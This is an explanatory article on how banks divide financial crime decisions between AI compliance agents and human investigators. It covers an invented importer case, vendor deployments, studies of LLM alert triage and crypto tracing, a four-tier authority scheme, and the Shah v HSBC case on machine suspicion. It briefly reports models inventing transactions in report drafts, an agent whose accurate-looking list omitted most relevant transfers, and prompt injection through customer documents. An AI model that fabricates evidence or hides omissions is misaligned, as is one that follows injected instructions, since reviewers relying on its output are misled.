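# Decisions banks reserve for human financial crime investigators

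## How a financial crime case moves through a bank, and which steps are decisions

Governments require banks to help find financial crime. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) requires a bank to monitor its customers' transactions and to send the government a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when something meets a legal test of suspicion. SARs go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that serves as the national financial intelligence unit. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* on the SAR form gives a total of 4.37 million reports from 11,458 institutions for 2022. British banks report to the National Crime Agency, and each European Union country has its own financial intelligence unit. Sanctions law separately requires banks to prevent people and companies on a government's sanctions lists from moving money through the bank.

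Banks now give some of this work to compliance agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of a financial crime review by themselves, such as retrieving records, weighing them and recommending an outcome. Some decisions are reserved, meaning that the bank's rules require a named person to make them, whatever an agent recommends.

An invented example shows where those decisions fall. Calder Tile Imports has four employees and an account at a mid-sized US bank. It buys ceramic tiles abroad and sells them to building contractors, who pay by check or transfer. Starting in April, the account receives eleven cash deposits in five weeks, each between $8,500 and $9,700 and totaling about $101,000. Then it receives a $48,000 wire from Tavrin Marine Supply, a foreign company that has never paid Calder before. Importers normally send money abroad rather than receive it from there. The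 sender's name also resembles that of Tavrin Marine Services, a company (also invented) on the US sanctions list.

### The alerts

Monitoring software compares the account's activity with fixed rules, the account's history or the activity of similar customers, and raises an alert about the cash. Screening software compares the names in each payment with the sanctions lists and holds the wire.

Neither alert amounts to suspicion in the legal sense, as the deadline for filing a SAR shows. A US bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than from when the software flags it. *Suspicious Activity Reporting* explains this rule. It is a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal banking agencies agree on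 common standards.

An analyst first reviews the cash alert to decide whether it is a false positive. If Calder had opened a showroom that sells to the public, that would explain the deposits, and the analyst could close the alert. Nothing in the file suggests a showroom, so the analyst escalates the alert to a case. This step is a decision because closing the alert would have ended the matter, probably without anyone else looking at it. A mistaken closure would be fairly easy to correct, since the records remain and another month of cash deposits would trigger another alert.

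### The payment from Tavrin Marine Supply

The wire is more urgent because someone's money is on hold. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the US sanctions lists, and on 9 September 2026 it rewrote its advice on judging a possible match. The analyst first checks that the hit comes from an OFAC list, since screening tools also search the lists of other agencies and software vendors. The analyst then compares the whole list entry with everything the bank knows about the sender, including aliases, addresses, registration numbers and, for a person, date of birth and passport. Tavrin Marine Supply shares two words of its name and a port city with the listed company. A shared location is weak evidence, and even an identical address may not be enough, because several businesses can register at the same address. The bank asks for the sender's registration documents, which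 show a different company number and founding year.

All the steps so far are tasks. A task, such as gathering, comparing or drafting, produces material for somebody to use, and a mistake in it does no damage until somebody relies on it. A determination settles what the bank must do under the law or changes what happens to a person's money or reputation. Somebody who compares two company numbers is doing a task, and makes a determination only when declaring that Tavrin Marine Supply is or is not the listed company. The distinction can be less clear in practice. An agent that picks six documents out of forty to show the reviewer has not made a determination, but it has considerably influenced one.

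A true match is a confirmed finding that a party is the one on the list. If the analyst's evidence had pointed to a true match, the bank would have looked for a license or exemption permitting the payment. Without one, it would have had to block the money, which means freezing it in a separate interest-bearing account. Where the law forbids a deal but no listed party has an interest in the property, the bank rejects the payment instead. The bank must report a blocked or rejected payment to OFAC within 10 business days. Confirming a match by mistake would freeze $48,000 belonging to people who aren't on the list, while missing a true match would put the bank in breach of sanctions law.

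OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) warned that software flags innocent transactions and that at this point "human intervention becomes critical". It also advised banks to talk to OFAC before blocking unless they had an exact match or other inside knowledge. The 2015 advice contrasts a person with a name-matching program, so it does not show whether a modern agent could do the same research. Under the September 2026 text, OFAC no longer confirms matches or false positives, and the bank must reach its own risk-based conclusion. In Calder's case, the bank finds no match and releases the wire. The bank still does not know why a marine supplier is paying a tile importer, so that question goes into the other file.

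### The investigation

An investigator now gathers account statements, the bank's record of Calder's business and expected activity, company register entries, and press coverage. The investigator may also ask the customer. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed on 2 September 2026 that a bank may ask about the source of funds or the purpose of a transaction, so long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists. Calder's owner says that contractors have begun to pay in cash, but has no invoices to show for it, and says the wire was a refund. The investigator does not have to identify the underlying crime, if any, because the FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement. The investigator finishes by writing a conclusion and recommending whether to file a SAR.

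Compliance agents fit most easily into this part of the process. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers nearly all of it. One component turns raw alert data into structured summaries, and another masks confidential details before any text goes to an outside language model. A classifier ranks the likely types of crime. A planning agent then calls specialized agents, such as one for unusual payment volumes and one for high-risk countries, while another agent searches news and sanctions lists. One agent then drafts the SAR narrative, and another checks it against the reporting rules. Human investigators review and refine the result.

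The elaborate division of labor was meant to address a problem that Naik and colleagues found when they gave raw case data straight to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models invented transactions and customer contacts, and correcting the drafts used up the time that drafting had saved. Those models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current agents from their error rate. But verifying every line of a draft may still take as much time as the draft saves, and a reviewer who doesn't do it may pass on invented details.

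### The decision to report

The finished case goes to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. In a US bank this is often the BSA officer, who is responsible for the anti-money-laundering program. The board must appoint a "qualified individual or individuals" to the post, according to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, and examiners check that the officer has enough authority, independence and resources. A rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would also require the officer to be located in the United States, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The UK counterpart is the nominated officer, who receives reports of suspicion from the bank's staff and decides whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency.

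For a US bank, the main test is whether it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve illegal activity, evade BSA requirements or lack any apparent lawful purpose. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 on a separate form, and splitting up cash to avoid that form, known as structuring, is a crime. Calder's eleven deposits just under $10,000 look like structuring. But FinCEN (2025), in FAQs issued jointly with the banking agencies, stated that deposits near the threshold do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must have some reason to think that the customer meant to avoid the form, so the decision maker has to judge why the owner stayed below $10,000.

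The FFIEC calls the decision whether to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". It tells examiners to look at whether the bank has a sound process for making that decision. If a bank followed its process and decided not to file, examiners are told not to criticize it unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2020) drew on a 2018 survey of 13 banks, in which 42% of the cases that continued past the first review led to a SAR. The survey did not measure how often the decision maker disagreed with the investigator, which would better show how much the last step added. FinCEN's figure of 20 minutes for reviewing each new case is an estimate used to calculate paperwork costs, not a measurement.

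It allowed another 25 minutes for writing down why a case did not merit a report. In the October 2025 answers, FinCEN stated that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do for banks that choose to. This saves a lot of labor, but it may also leave very little evidence that anyone considered the case before deciding not to file.

US law also doesn't require a human decision for every SAR. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded to a bank that wanted to automate both the identification and the reporting of possible structuring. The OCC agreed that the plan was consistent with the law, on the understanding that guardrails would send higher-risk transactions to manual reviewers, according to the law firm Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance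 on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019). Calder's cash transactions alone might have qualified for automated reporting. The unexplained wire makes the case a poor candidate, and the BSA officer reads the file and decides to report.

Filing is again mostly task work: completing the form, attaching data and submitting the report electronically. FinCEN estimates that each SAR takes an average of 1.98 hours, including the review of cases, while a survey of 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, put the figure at 21.41 hours. Once filed, the report is available to federal, state and local investigators. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over it. The bank may not tell Calder that the report exists, so the firm has no occasion to correct a mistaken suspicion.

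### The police and the account

A month later, a federal agent calls and asks for the documents behind the SAR, which the bank must provide without a subpoena. The agent also asks the bank to keep the account open so that investigators can see where the cash goes next. The FFIEC advises banks to get this second request in writing, in a keep-open letter that states its purpose and duration. The letter does not bind the bank, which still decides by its own standards whether to keep the customer.

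A grand jury subpoena about Calder would have been a reason to review the account, but not in itself a reason to file a SAR. Law enforcement discourages banks from mentioning such a subpoena in a SAR. Banks must never refer in a SAR to a national security letter, which is a secret demand for records from the FBI or another federal authority.

Calder's bank agrees to wait 90 days. The cash is still coming in when the period ends, and a committee of senior compliance and legal staff votes to close the account. Ending a relationship because of financial crime risk is called a customer exit. A small importer that loses its account may be unable to pay suppliers or wages until another bank accepts it. The bank may tell Calder that the closure relates to suspected fraud, if that is the reason, but it must still keep the SAR secret.

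### Four decisions and one signature

Banks usually reserve four of these decisions for people. The legal test for filing a SAR depends partly on a state of mind, and it is debatable whether software can have one. Confirming a true match carries strict liability under US sanctions law, so the bank can owe a penalty even if nobody there knew that a payment was forbidden. Ending a customer relationship can seriously harm someone who has done nothing wrong. Dealings with law enforcement depend on trust and discretion between people who may need to speak freely. Some of these reasons are stronger arguments for using a human than others. For example, the bank is strictly liable whether a person or a program made the mistake, which is a reason to use whichever makes fewer mistakes.

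The usual way to combine an agent with a reserved decision is a four-eyes control, a rule that one party prepares an action and a second must approve it before it takes effect. Suppose an agent had assembled Calder's file, drafted the narrative and recommended filing. If the BSA officer rejects or changes that recommendation, this is an override. If the officer approves it, the review may have been substantive or nominal. In a substantive review, the officer has the time, evidence and authority to reach a different result, and uses them to examine the deposit records, read the owner's explanation and consider rejecting the recommendation. In a nominal review, or rubber-stamping, the officer is working through a long queue, sees a tidy draft and approves it without examining the evidence. Nominal review need not involve bad intent, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough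 checking, a habit called automation bias.

The bank's system can record both approvals the same way, as a name and a time. So when a bank says that "a human decides", readers still need to know which decisions it reserves for people and whether the person who signs could have refused.

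## What banks let agents decide alone: FNBO and tiers of authority

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses AI compliance agents on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The bank says the agents halve the time its staff need to research an alert (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

Two of the agents come from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime. One works on enhanced due diligence, the closer review banks give higher-risk customers. It collects the customer's transactions, history and relationships, then gives the investigator a recommendation, a short rationale and suggested next steps, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026). The other works on sanctions alerts like the one that held Calder's wire. It recommends an outcome and writes notes with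 the supporting evidence, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025).

David Dawson, FNBO's BSA officer, wanted the agents because investigators who gathered information by hand from several systems had different starting points for their cases. FNBO now spends 50% less time on due diligence and sanctions alerts, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. The bank's fraud team also uses a tool from another vendor. According to Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation*, that tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35–40%, which implies that a fraud case used to take about half an hour. All these figures come from companies promoting their products, and the figures measure speed rather than the quality of the decisions.

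At FNBO, a person makes the final decision in due diligence, since Nasdaq Verafin designed that agent to produce recommendations for human review. For sanctions alerts, who decides depends on a setting called "auto-dispositioning", which Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* describes. If a bank turns it on, the agent clears an alert or sends it to a person without needing anyone's approval. Otherwise, an analyst reads the agent's recommendation and decides. Dawson's remarks in the company's material don't establish which setting FNBO uses.

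Dawson said the agents identified "100% of cases requiring further review" in the bank's quality checks. This figure is more useful than the time saved because it concerns missed cases, but Dawson gave no sample size. If the checks covered 60 cases that needed review, an agent that misses one in twenty would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

Other customers have probably let the agents do more than recommend. In June 2026 Nasdaq announced that more than 650 institutions had adopted the agents, and that the sanctions agent had cut the work of reviewing alerts by up to 90%. A bank would struggle to cut that much work if a person still opened every alert.

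### Where other banks put the decision

Amalgamated Bank in New York has been more explicit. In May, it announced that human investigators will keep full authority over decisions, including SAR filings, when they use a new AI agent for money-laundering investigations (Amalgamated Bank, 2026). The bank is helping to design the agent with FIS, which supplies software to banks, and Anthropic, whose Claude models the agent uses for reasoning. The Canadian bank BMO is also helping to develop it. Bacudo (2026), in *FIS & Anthropic launch AI agent for bank crime probes*, reported that investigators will remain responsible for final decisions.

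Amalgamated also expects the agent to bring the highest-risk cases to investigators' attention. This gives the agent some influence over outcomes even if investigators have full authority over every case, because they may never reach the ones it ranked last.

HSBC has handed over more of the early work. In February 2024 Silent Eight (2024), a Singapore-founded compliance software company, announced that HSBC would adopt its "Automated Alert Closure for Transactions", which investigates and resolves alerts in real time. FF News reported that Matt Brown, HSBC's head of compliance services, wanted to be able to "close alerts quickly and accurately". HSBC is also an investor in Silent Eight, and HSBC Ventures' *Why we invested in* describes the product as automating compliance decisions that people typically make, such as judging alerts. Silent Eight now also lists Standard Chartered, Emirates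 NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank as clients and says its agents execute decisions in line with each bank's policy. The client list doesn't show how much authority any of these banks has given the software.

Amalgamated's promise about SARs is compatible with HSBC's announcement about alerts. A bank could truthfully say that people decide on every SAR even if software closes most of the alerts that might have led to one.

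### What the published tests found

Naik and colleagues rejected an "approve-and-go" design for Co-Investigator AI, the report-drafting system described earlier. They wanted people to do more than approve drafts, and the system uses investigators' edits to improve later ones.

Six investigators from a global fintech company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and reported that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of the time. The 61% is based on the investigators' opinions rather than measured time, and because the scale starts at 1, 3.06 is almost exactly its midpoint. The investigators found the drafts moderately useful, but their ratings don't measure whether a reviewer would notice a wrong draft.

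*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) covers an earlier step, choosing which alerts deserve a case. For each alert, the system retrieves bank policy, the customer's profile, transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite this evidence for its claims. A checking program sends the answer back if a citation doesn't exist or an amount or date is wrong. The system then changes or removes a key fact and runs the model again to see whether the recommendation and the reasons change as they should.

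The test used synthetic data because banks rarely release real transactions. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of confidential records at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. Torres and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the alerts and tested on the latest 20%.

The full system had a recall of 0.75, meaning it escalated 75% of suspicious alerts, and a precision of 0.53, meaning 53% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. A simple threshold-based rule had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.18. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the system would send investigators about 142 alerts and miss 25 suspicious ones, while the rule would send about 433 and miss 22.

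That trade-off is attractive if the system only sorts the investigators' queue. If it could also dismiss alerts by itself, up to a quarter of the suspicious ones might never become cases. The study did not include human analysts, so we can't tell whether they would do better.

In the full system, 98% of the citations pointed to evidence that existed, compared with 62% for a language model working without retrieval. But when the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the model adjusted its answer properly only 76% of the time. In the other cases, the evidence a reviewer found by checking the citations might have had little to do with the recommendation.

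The best evidence of how well current agents can follow money comes from cryptocurrency. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers on the public Ethereum blockchain. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, started each case with a few known transfers, queried accounts for up to 50 rounds, and submitted a list of the transfers it classified as related. The researchers compared this list with existing annotations of each case.

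The agent's median precision was 95% and its median recall was 66%, so the transfers it included were usually correct, but it missed many others. In the three largest cases, it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers. In the Bybit exchange case, it stopped after seeing only about 2% of the 199,518 relevant transfers and submitted 2,085, of which 94% were correct.

The omissions had more than one cause. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, yet it submitted six transfers, only one of which was correct. Some omissions were harmless. In another case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had a value of zero.

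An investigator who checked the Bybit list line by line would have found nearly every entry correct, but could not have told from the list that 99% of the relevant transfers were missing. The percentages will be different at a bank, which sees fewer accounts but knows who owns them. Omissions are also hard to check for at a bank, and this matters a great deal in deciding what an agent may do alone.

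### Ten determinations in four tiers

A decision tier is a level in a bank's scheme for what an agent may do alone, may only recommend, and may not do. The scheme here is illustrative and separate from the risk tiers in the OCC's 2026 framework.

- **Tier 1:** The agent decides, and people check a sample afterwards.
- **Tier 2:** The agent acts, but a person watches and can stop or reverse the action within a set time. This is called human-on-the-loop.
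- **Tier 3:** The agent recommends, and nothing happens until a named person approves. This is human-in-the-loop, with the agent as the party that prepares the action in a four-eyes control.
- **Tier 4:** The agent supplies evidence but may not recommend. A named person or committee decides.

The tier of each determination depends on four criteria: whether the bank can undo it, what legal effect it has, what harm a mistake would do, and how easily a reviewer could find the mistake. Averaging the criteria would be wrong, because a decision that is easy to check may still ruin somebody's business. A bad result on one criterion can be enough to move a determination up a tier.

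| Determination | Tier | Can the bank undo it? | Legal effect | Harm if wrong | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate an alert to a case | 1 | Yes, by closing the case | None | Wasted work | Easy, since an investigator reads it next |
| Close a plainly false alert | 1 | Usually, if someone notices | No report follows | A missed crime | Easy for one alert, hard for thousands |
| Hold a payment for review | 2 | Yes, by releasing it | Temporary | A late payment | Easy |
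| File a SAR on a clear pattern of structured cash | 2 | Only by amending the report | Meets the duty to report | Suspicion that the customer can't answer | Fairly easy, from amounts and dates |
| Close an alert by accepting an explanation | 3 | Yes, if someone notices | No report follows | A missed crime | Hard, since the explanation may be false |
| Close a case without a SAR | 3 | Yes, if someone notices | Treats the legal test as unmet | A missed crime and a possible penalty | Moderate, with a full file |
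| File any other SAR | 3 | Only by amending the report | Meets the duty to report | Suspicion that the customer can't answer | Moderate, with a full file |
| Confirm a true match and block the payment | 3 | Not quickly | Freezes property | An innocent party loses the use of its money | Fairly easy, from identifying details |
| Exit a customer | 4 | Rarely in practice | Ends the contract | Unpaid wages and suppliers | Hard, since it depends on a forecast |
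| Keep an account open for the police | 4 | Yes, but money may already have left | The bank keeps the risk | Further crime, or an exposed investigation | Hard, since the police may not share their reasons |

Some of these placements are debatable. Putting the SAR in tier 2 relies on the OCC's 2019 letter on automated reporting. The 30-day deadline leaves time for a person to stop the report, perhaps within five days. But the agent would need some sign, beyond the amounts, that the customer meant to avoid the $10,000 form. If that sign is open to interpretation, the case belongs in tier 3.

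Blocking a payment is in tier 3 because the evidence is compact and an agent's comparison of names, dates and company numbers is a useful second opinion, though blocking is serious enough that it could arguably go in tier 4. Exiting a customer is in tier 4 because it depends much more on judgment. A committee that reads "recommend exit" at the top of a file may start from that answer and look for reasons to agree, so it has to form its own view. This will make exits slower, and perhaps less consistent.

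In Calder's case, an agent could have escalated the cash alert alone. A person would have had to decide whether to release the wire, because the bank released it only after accepting documents from the sender. The SAR would also have gone to tier 3, because the case involved more than cash, and the account closure would have gone to tier 4.

### Closing an alert is a decision not to report

The weakest part of this scheme is the second row of the table. If an agent had closed Calder's cash alert, the bank would have filed no SAR, and no person would have made that decision. When an agent closes an alert alone, it in effect decides not to report, even if people sign every SAR the bank files.

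A wrong closure is also much harder to find than a wrong escalation. An investigator who opens a wrongly escalated case soon sees that nothing in it is suspicious, but nobody looks at a closed alert again unless the bank samples it or the customer triggers another one.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 alerts a year and lets an agent close 40,000 that look plainly false. If one closure in a thousand is wrong, the agent has closed 40 alerts that should have become cases. A quality team that samples 500 closures has about a 61% chance of finding no mistakes, and would have to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The agent would miss more if it could close any alert. With 3,000 suspicious alerts in the year and the recall that Torres and colleagues measured, it would fail to escalate 750.

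A good objection to all this is that banks have always let software decide what not to report, because every monitoring rule has a threshold and nobody examines what falls below it. Banks later added scoring systems that automatically suppressed alerts below a set level of risk, according to Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*. Nobody calls a threshold a decision not to file a SAR, so by this argument an agent's closure of an alert shouldn't be called one either.

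Whether an agent that closes an alert is doing an investigator's job depends on why it closed the alert. Closing an alert because two records are duplicates, or because the customer is a person and the listed party is a ship, is much like applying a threshold, which people choose in advance and can test and apply to everyone. But an agent that reads Calder's account of its cash sales and finds it believable has weighed the evidence about a particular customer, which is what an investigator does.

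That is why the scheme has two rows for closing alerts. In tier 1, a recorded fact must rule the alert out. If closing the alert depends on believing what someone says, a person decides. The rule must be especially strict for sanctions alerts, because closing one releases the payment and the bank may never get the money back.

Repeated closures for the same customer also need a limit. Each of Calder's deposits might look harmless alone, so an agent that judged them separately could close eleven alerts and miss the pattern. A bank could require human review before an agent closes a third alert on the same customer within, say, six months.

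One advantage of an agent is that it can easily record its reasons for every closure, while a busy analyst may write very little. Auditors may need these records to test, because US regulators have been probing false negative rates, or how often monitoring systems miss suspicious activity, according to KPMG (2025). But Torres and colleagues suggest running their full process only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts to save money. A bank that did this would have the least detailed records for the alerts it dismissed.

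### Whether to give agents more of the decisions

One argument for moving more decisions to agents is that the present system can work poorly. With the threshold rule in the Torres test, more than four in five escalated alerts were false. People who review such alerts all day get tired, and two analysts may treat the same facts differently. An agent applies the same policy all week. It is also faster, which matters to people whose payments are on hold and to police, who want a report while the money is still in the account.

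In March 2026 Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said US regulators wanted to let banks devote more resources to "the areas that present the highest risk" (quoted in course slides from UNC School of Law, 2026). Closing false alerts automatically is an obvious way to free those resources. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored reviewers miss the mistakes of an AI that is usually right, so keeping a person in the process may add less safety than it seems to.

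Consistency, however, is only good when the policy is right. Ten analysts with different blind spots will miss different things, while one agent will make the same mistake on every similar alert, perhaps for months. Criminals can also exploit a predictable system by trying small variations until one gets through. Torres and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in an untrusted document could manipulate the model, and customers under investigation often supply the documents. Letting the agent decide alone also removes the person who might recognize when not to trust its output. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success now depends more on this skill than on getting information faster.

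Both sides most need a comparison of agents and human analysts on the same real alerts, and neither has one. Banks could produce one. Torres and colleagues recommend running a system on a bank's past alerts without letting it affect anything, and then deploying it with human approval. For the comparison, the bank should also have experienced investigators reexamine a large sample of the alerts that both the agent and the analysts would have closed, since otherwise their shared mistakes would count as successes.

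If the agent missed fewer suspicious alerts than the analysts did, the bank would have a good case for moving decisions to close alerts based on an explanation from tier 3 to tier 2. A similar result would be a much weaker case for giving the agent more authority over customer exits. Even a very accurate agent will sometimes be wrong about a business like Calder, and the owner will then need to reach someone who can hear their objection and reopen the account.

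## Whether software can hold the suspicion the law requires: Shah v HSBC

One reason to reserve the SAR decision for a person is that the legal test depends on what somebody suspects. If only people can suspect things, a compliance agent can't meet the test, however accurate it is. Lawyers for a customer of HSBC's private bank made a version of this argument in an English lawsuit that began in 2007 and went to trial in 2011.

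### Four delayed payments

Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, and his wife had accounts with HSBC Private Bank in London. In July 2006 he moved about $28 million there from Crédit Agricole in Geneva. He said that someone was trying to get into his affairs at Crédit Agricole, and that he would soon want to send the money back. When he asked HSBC to do so in September, the bank replied only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

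HSBC had sent a SAR to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), the predecessor of the National Crime Agency, and was waiting for the agency's consent to pay. It later did the same with three other payments. The Court of Appeal's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010) gives the dates:

| Shah's instruction | Amount | Report to SOCA | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2006 | $28,807,432.88 | 21 September | 2 October | 3 October |
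| 26 September 2006 | $7,282.50 | 28 September | None, as Shah canceled on 29 September | None |
| 6 February 2007 | $8,904,910.65 | 7 February | 14 February | 15 February |
| 28 February 2007 | £457,956.66 | 28 February | 2 March | 5 March |

The longest delay was 13 days. Investigators found no connection between the transfers and any crime, according to *Suspicious minds* (2011), a briefing on the case by the law firm Clifford Chance.

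The smallest payment, $7,282.50, caused the most trouble. Shah owed it to a former employee, who went to the Zimbabwean police when it didn't arrive and told them that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank later made Shah move his investments into lower-yielding government securities, and in April 2007 it seized them. Shah blamed HSBC and claimed more than $300 million, mostly in lost interest.

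A bank ordinarily breaks its contract if it fails to carry out a payment instruction. HSBC argued in its defense that it had suspected the money came from crime.

### What it means to suspect

The test for suspicion comes from the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006). Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at a London railway station and submitted time sheets for people who did not work there, and the wages went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might come from crime was enough to convict her.

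The Court of Appeal thought these words could mislead a jury. To suspect something, a person must think it possible, and the possibility must be "more than fanciful". Mere unease is not enough, but the suspicion does not have to be clear, firmly grounded or reasonable. In some cases a jury may also have to consider whether the suspicion was settled, for example if the defendant suspected something and then honestly dismissed the idea after more thought. The court upheld Da Silva's convictions anyway.

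Eight days later the same judge, Lord Justice Longmore, applied this test to banks in the Court of Appeal case *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006). A company had told NatWest to pay £235,000 for a consignment of mobile phones, and NatWest refused. The company's lawyer argued that the bank's only grounds were that the deal involved phones and an offshore account. Longmore answered that suspicion is "a subjective fact" that needs no reasonable grounds, and that the employee "either suspects or he does not".

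This test gives no credit for good evidence, which an agent could supply. It depends entirely on somebody having had a certain thought.

### The argument about a computer program

Shah's lawyers raised the possibility that a computer had produced HSBC's suspicion, though they had no evidence for it. They argued that a suspicion a computer program generated automatically "would have been no suspicion held by a human being", so the statute would not cover it. Their other three objections were that the suspicion was irrational, that the bank's own negligence had caused it, and that it was a mistake.

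In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), Mr Justice Hamblen of the High Court first considered whether software can hold the suspicion the law requires. He wrote that the argument that it cannot "may well be correct" if no human held a suspicion. But he did not think this was ever likely to happen, because human decisions were "an inevitable part of the disclosure process".

In the Court of Appeal, Longmore wrote that the position "may be less clear in theory", but that it was "almost impossible to suppose" that a report could reach SOCA without human input. HSBC's solicitor had also stated that at least three employees were suspicious of each transaction. Longmore ruled that the argument should not be part of the trial.

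So neither court decided whether software can suspect. Both relied on a prediction about how banks would work, and that prediction has held up poorly. Nine years after the appeal, the OCC accepted a US bank's plan to automate some suspicious activity reports.

The two judges also required different things of people. Hamblen wrote about a suspicion that a human holds, while Longmore wrote about human input, which is much easier to supply. An employee who sets the alert threshold, or presses a button to send a batch of reports, has provided input without suspecting any particular customer.

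Shah argued that a machine's suspicion should not count, which would have left HSBC with no excuse for holding his money. A UK bank that lets a software agent stop payments by itself may face the same argument, and it could not answer, as HSBC did, that three of its employees were suspicious.

### Why HSBC had to prove its suspicion

Hamblen had dismissed the claim over the payments without a trial because Shah did not accuse the bank of bad faith. The Court of Appeal disagreed. A customer whose bank has ignored an instruction has a strong claim on its face, so the bank must prove the suspicion that excuses it. A solicitor's statement that various unnamed employees had been suspicious was not enough.

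HSBC pointed out that a solicitor's letter had been enough to prove the bank's suspicion in K Ltd. But the customer in that case wanted an urgent order for the bank to pay when the authorities had refused consent. A bank employee who explained the refusal at that stage might have committed the crime of tipping off a suspect. By the time of a full trial, Longmore wrote, "the dust will have settled". If HSBC were right, banks would have "carte blanche" to refuse their customers' instructions without any court looking into it.

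After another appeal in 2011, HSBC did not have to identify the employees who had started the reports, as Clifford Chance explained. The judges expected the bank to call one witness, its nominated officer.

### The nominated officer's evidence

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court judgment that followed the trial, Mr Justice Supperstone first had to decide whose state of mind counted as the bank's. Shah's lawyers argued that it was that of the staff who managed the account. Supperstone chose Michael Wigley, the nominated officer, because Wigley had the authority to decide on reports and had used his own judgment. It did not matter that Wigley worked for a different HSBC company, or that nobody could find a document appointing him.

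Wigley testified over six days and gave seven reasons for his first report. The account staff were suspicious, and the compliance department agreed. The money had arrived and was leaving again within months, which looked to him like layering, or moving money around to hide where it came from. He found Shah's explanation for this implausible. The sum was the largest he had ever had to seek consent for. He also considered an earlier SAR from 2004, Shah's connection with Zimbabwe, and his own lack of knowledge about where the money had been before Crédit Agricole.

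Some of these reasons proved weak. Shah's account manager had already checked his explanation with Crédit Agricole, and Wigley agreed that the transfers would not have looked like layering if he had known this. Wigley had made no note of his reasoning. A clerk drafted the SAR, which, according to Shah's lawyer, gave only three of the bank's reasons. Wigley accepted that if he had considered only those three, he would probably not have suspected money laundering.

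Supperstone nevertheless found that Wigley "honestly and genuinely suspected" that the money was criminal property, and under the Da Silva test this was enough. He also found that Shah's contract contained an unwritten term allowing HSBC to refuse a payment it suspected was money laundering until it had consent. The bank needed this term because the money was in fact clean, so paying it out would not have been a crime.

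Shah would have lost even if Wigley had been a bad witness. Supperstone found that Zimbabwe's central bank had probably been investigating Shah before September 2006, and that it acted mainly on its own concerns. HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure, and Shah could have paid his former employee from other funds.

An agent might have done some of Wigley's work better. It could have found a recorded call in which the account manager told a colleague that she had checked Shah's explanation, and HSBC might then have paid him on time. The agent would also have kept a log of its reasons. But HSBC needed a witness who could honestly swear that they had suspected the money was criminal.

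### The duty to report without suspecting anyone

The dispute over Shah's payments turned on actual suspicion. The duty to send a report is wider.

Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies to people in regulated businesses such as banks. Somebody who learns through their work that another person may be laundering money commits an offence by failing to report it as soon as practicable, if either of two conditions holds:

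- **Actual suspicion:** they know or suspect that the other person is laundering money.
- **Reasonable grounds:** they have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it, whether or not they do.

They must also be able to identify the person or find the money, or have information that could help do either. They can report to the nominated officer or directly to the National Crime Agency.

The government's explanatory notes to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 describe the second condition as a negligence test, which a person can fail without suspecting anything. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An employee who did not suspect anything has a defense if the employer never provided the required training.

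Section 331, *Failure to disclose*, applies the same two conditions to nominated officers, but only for information they receive through a report under section 330.

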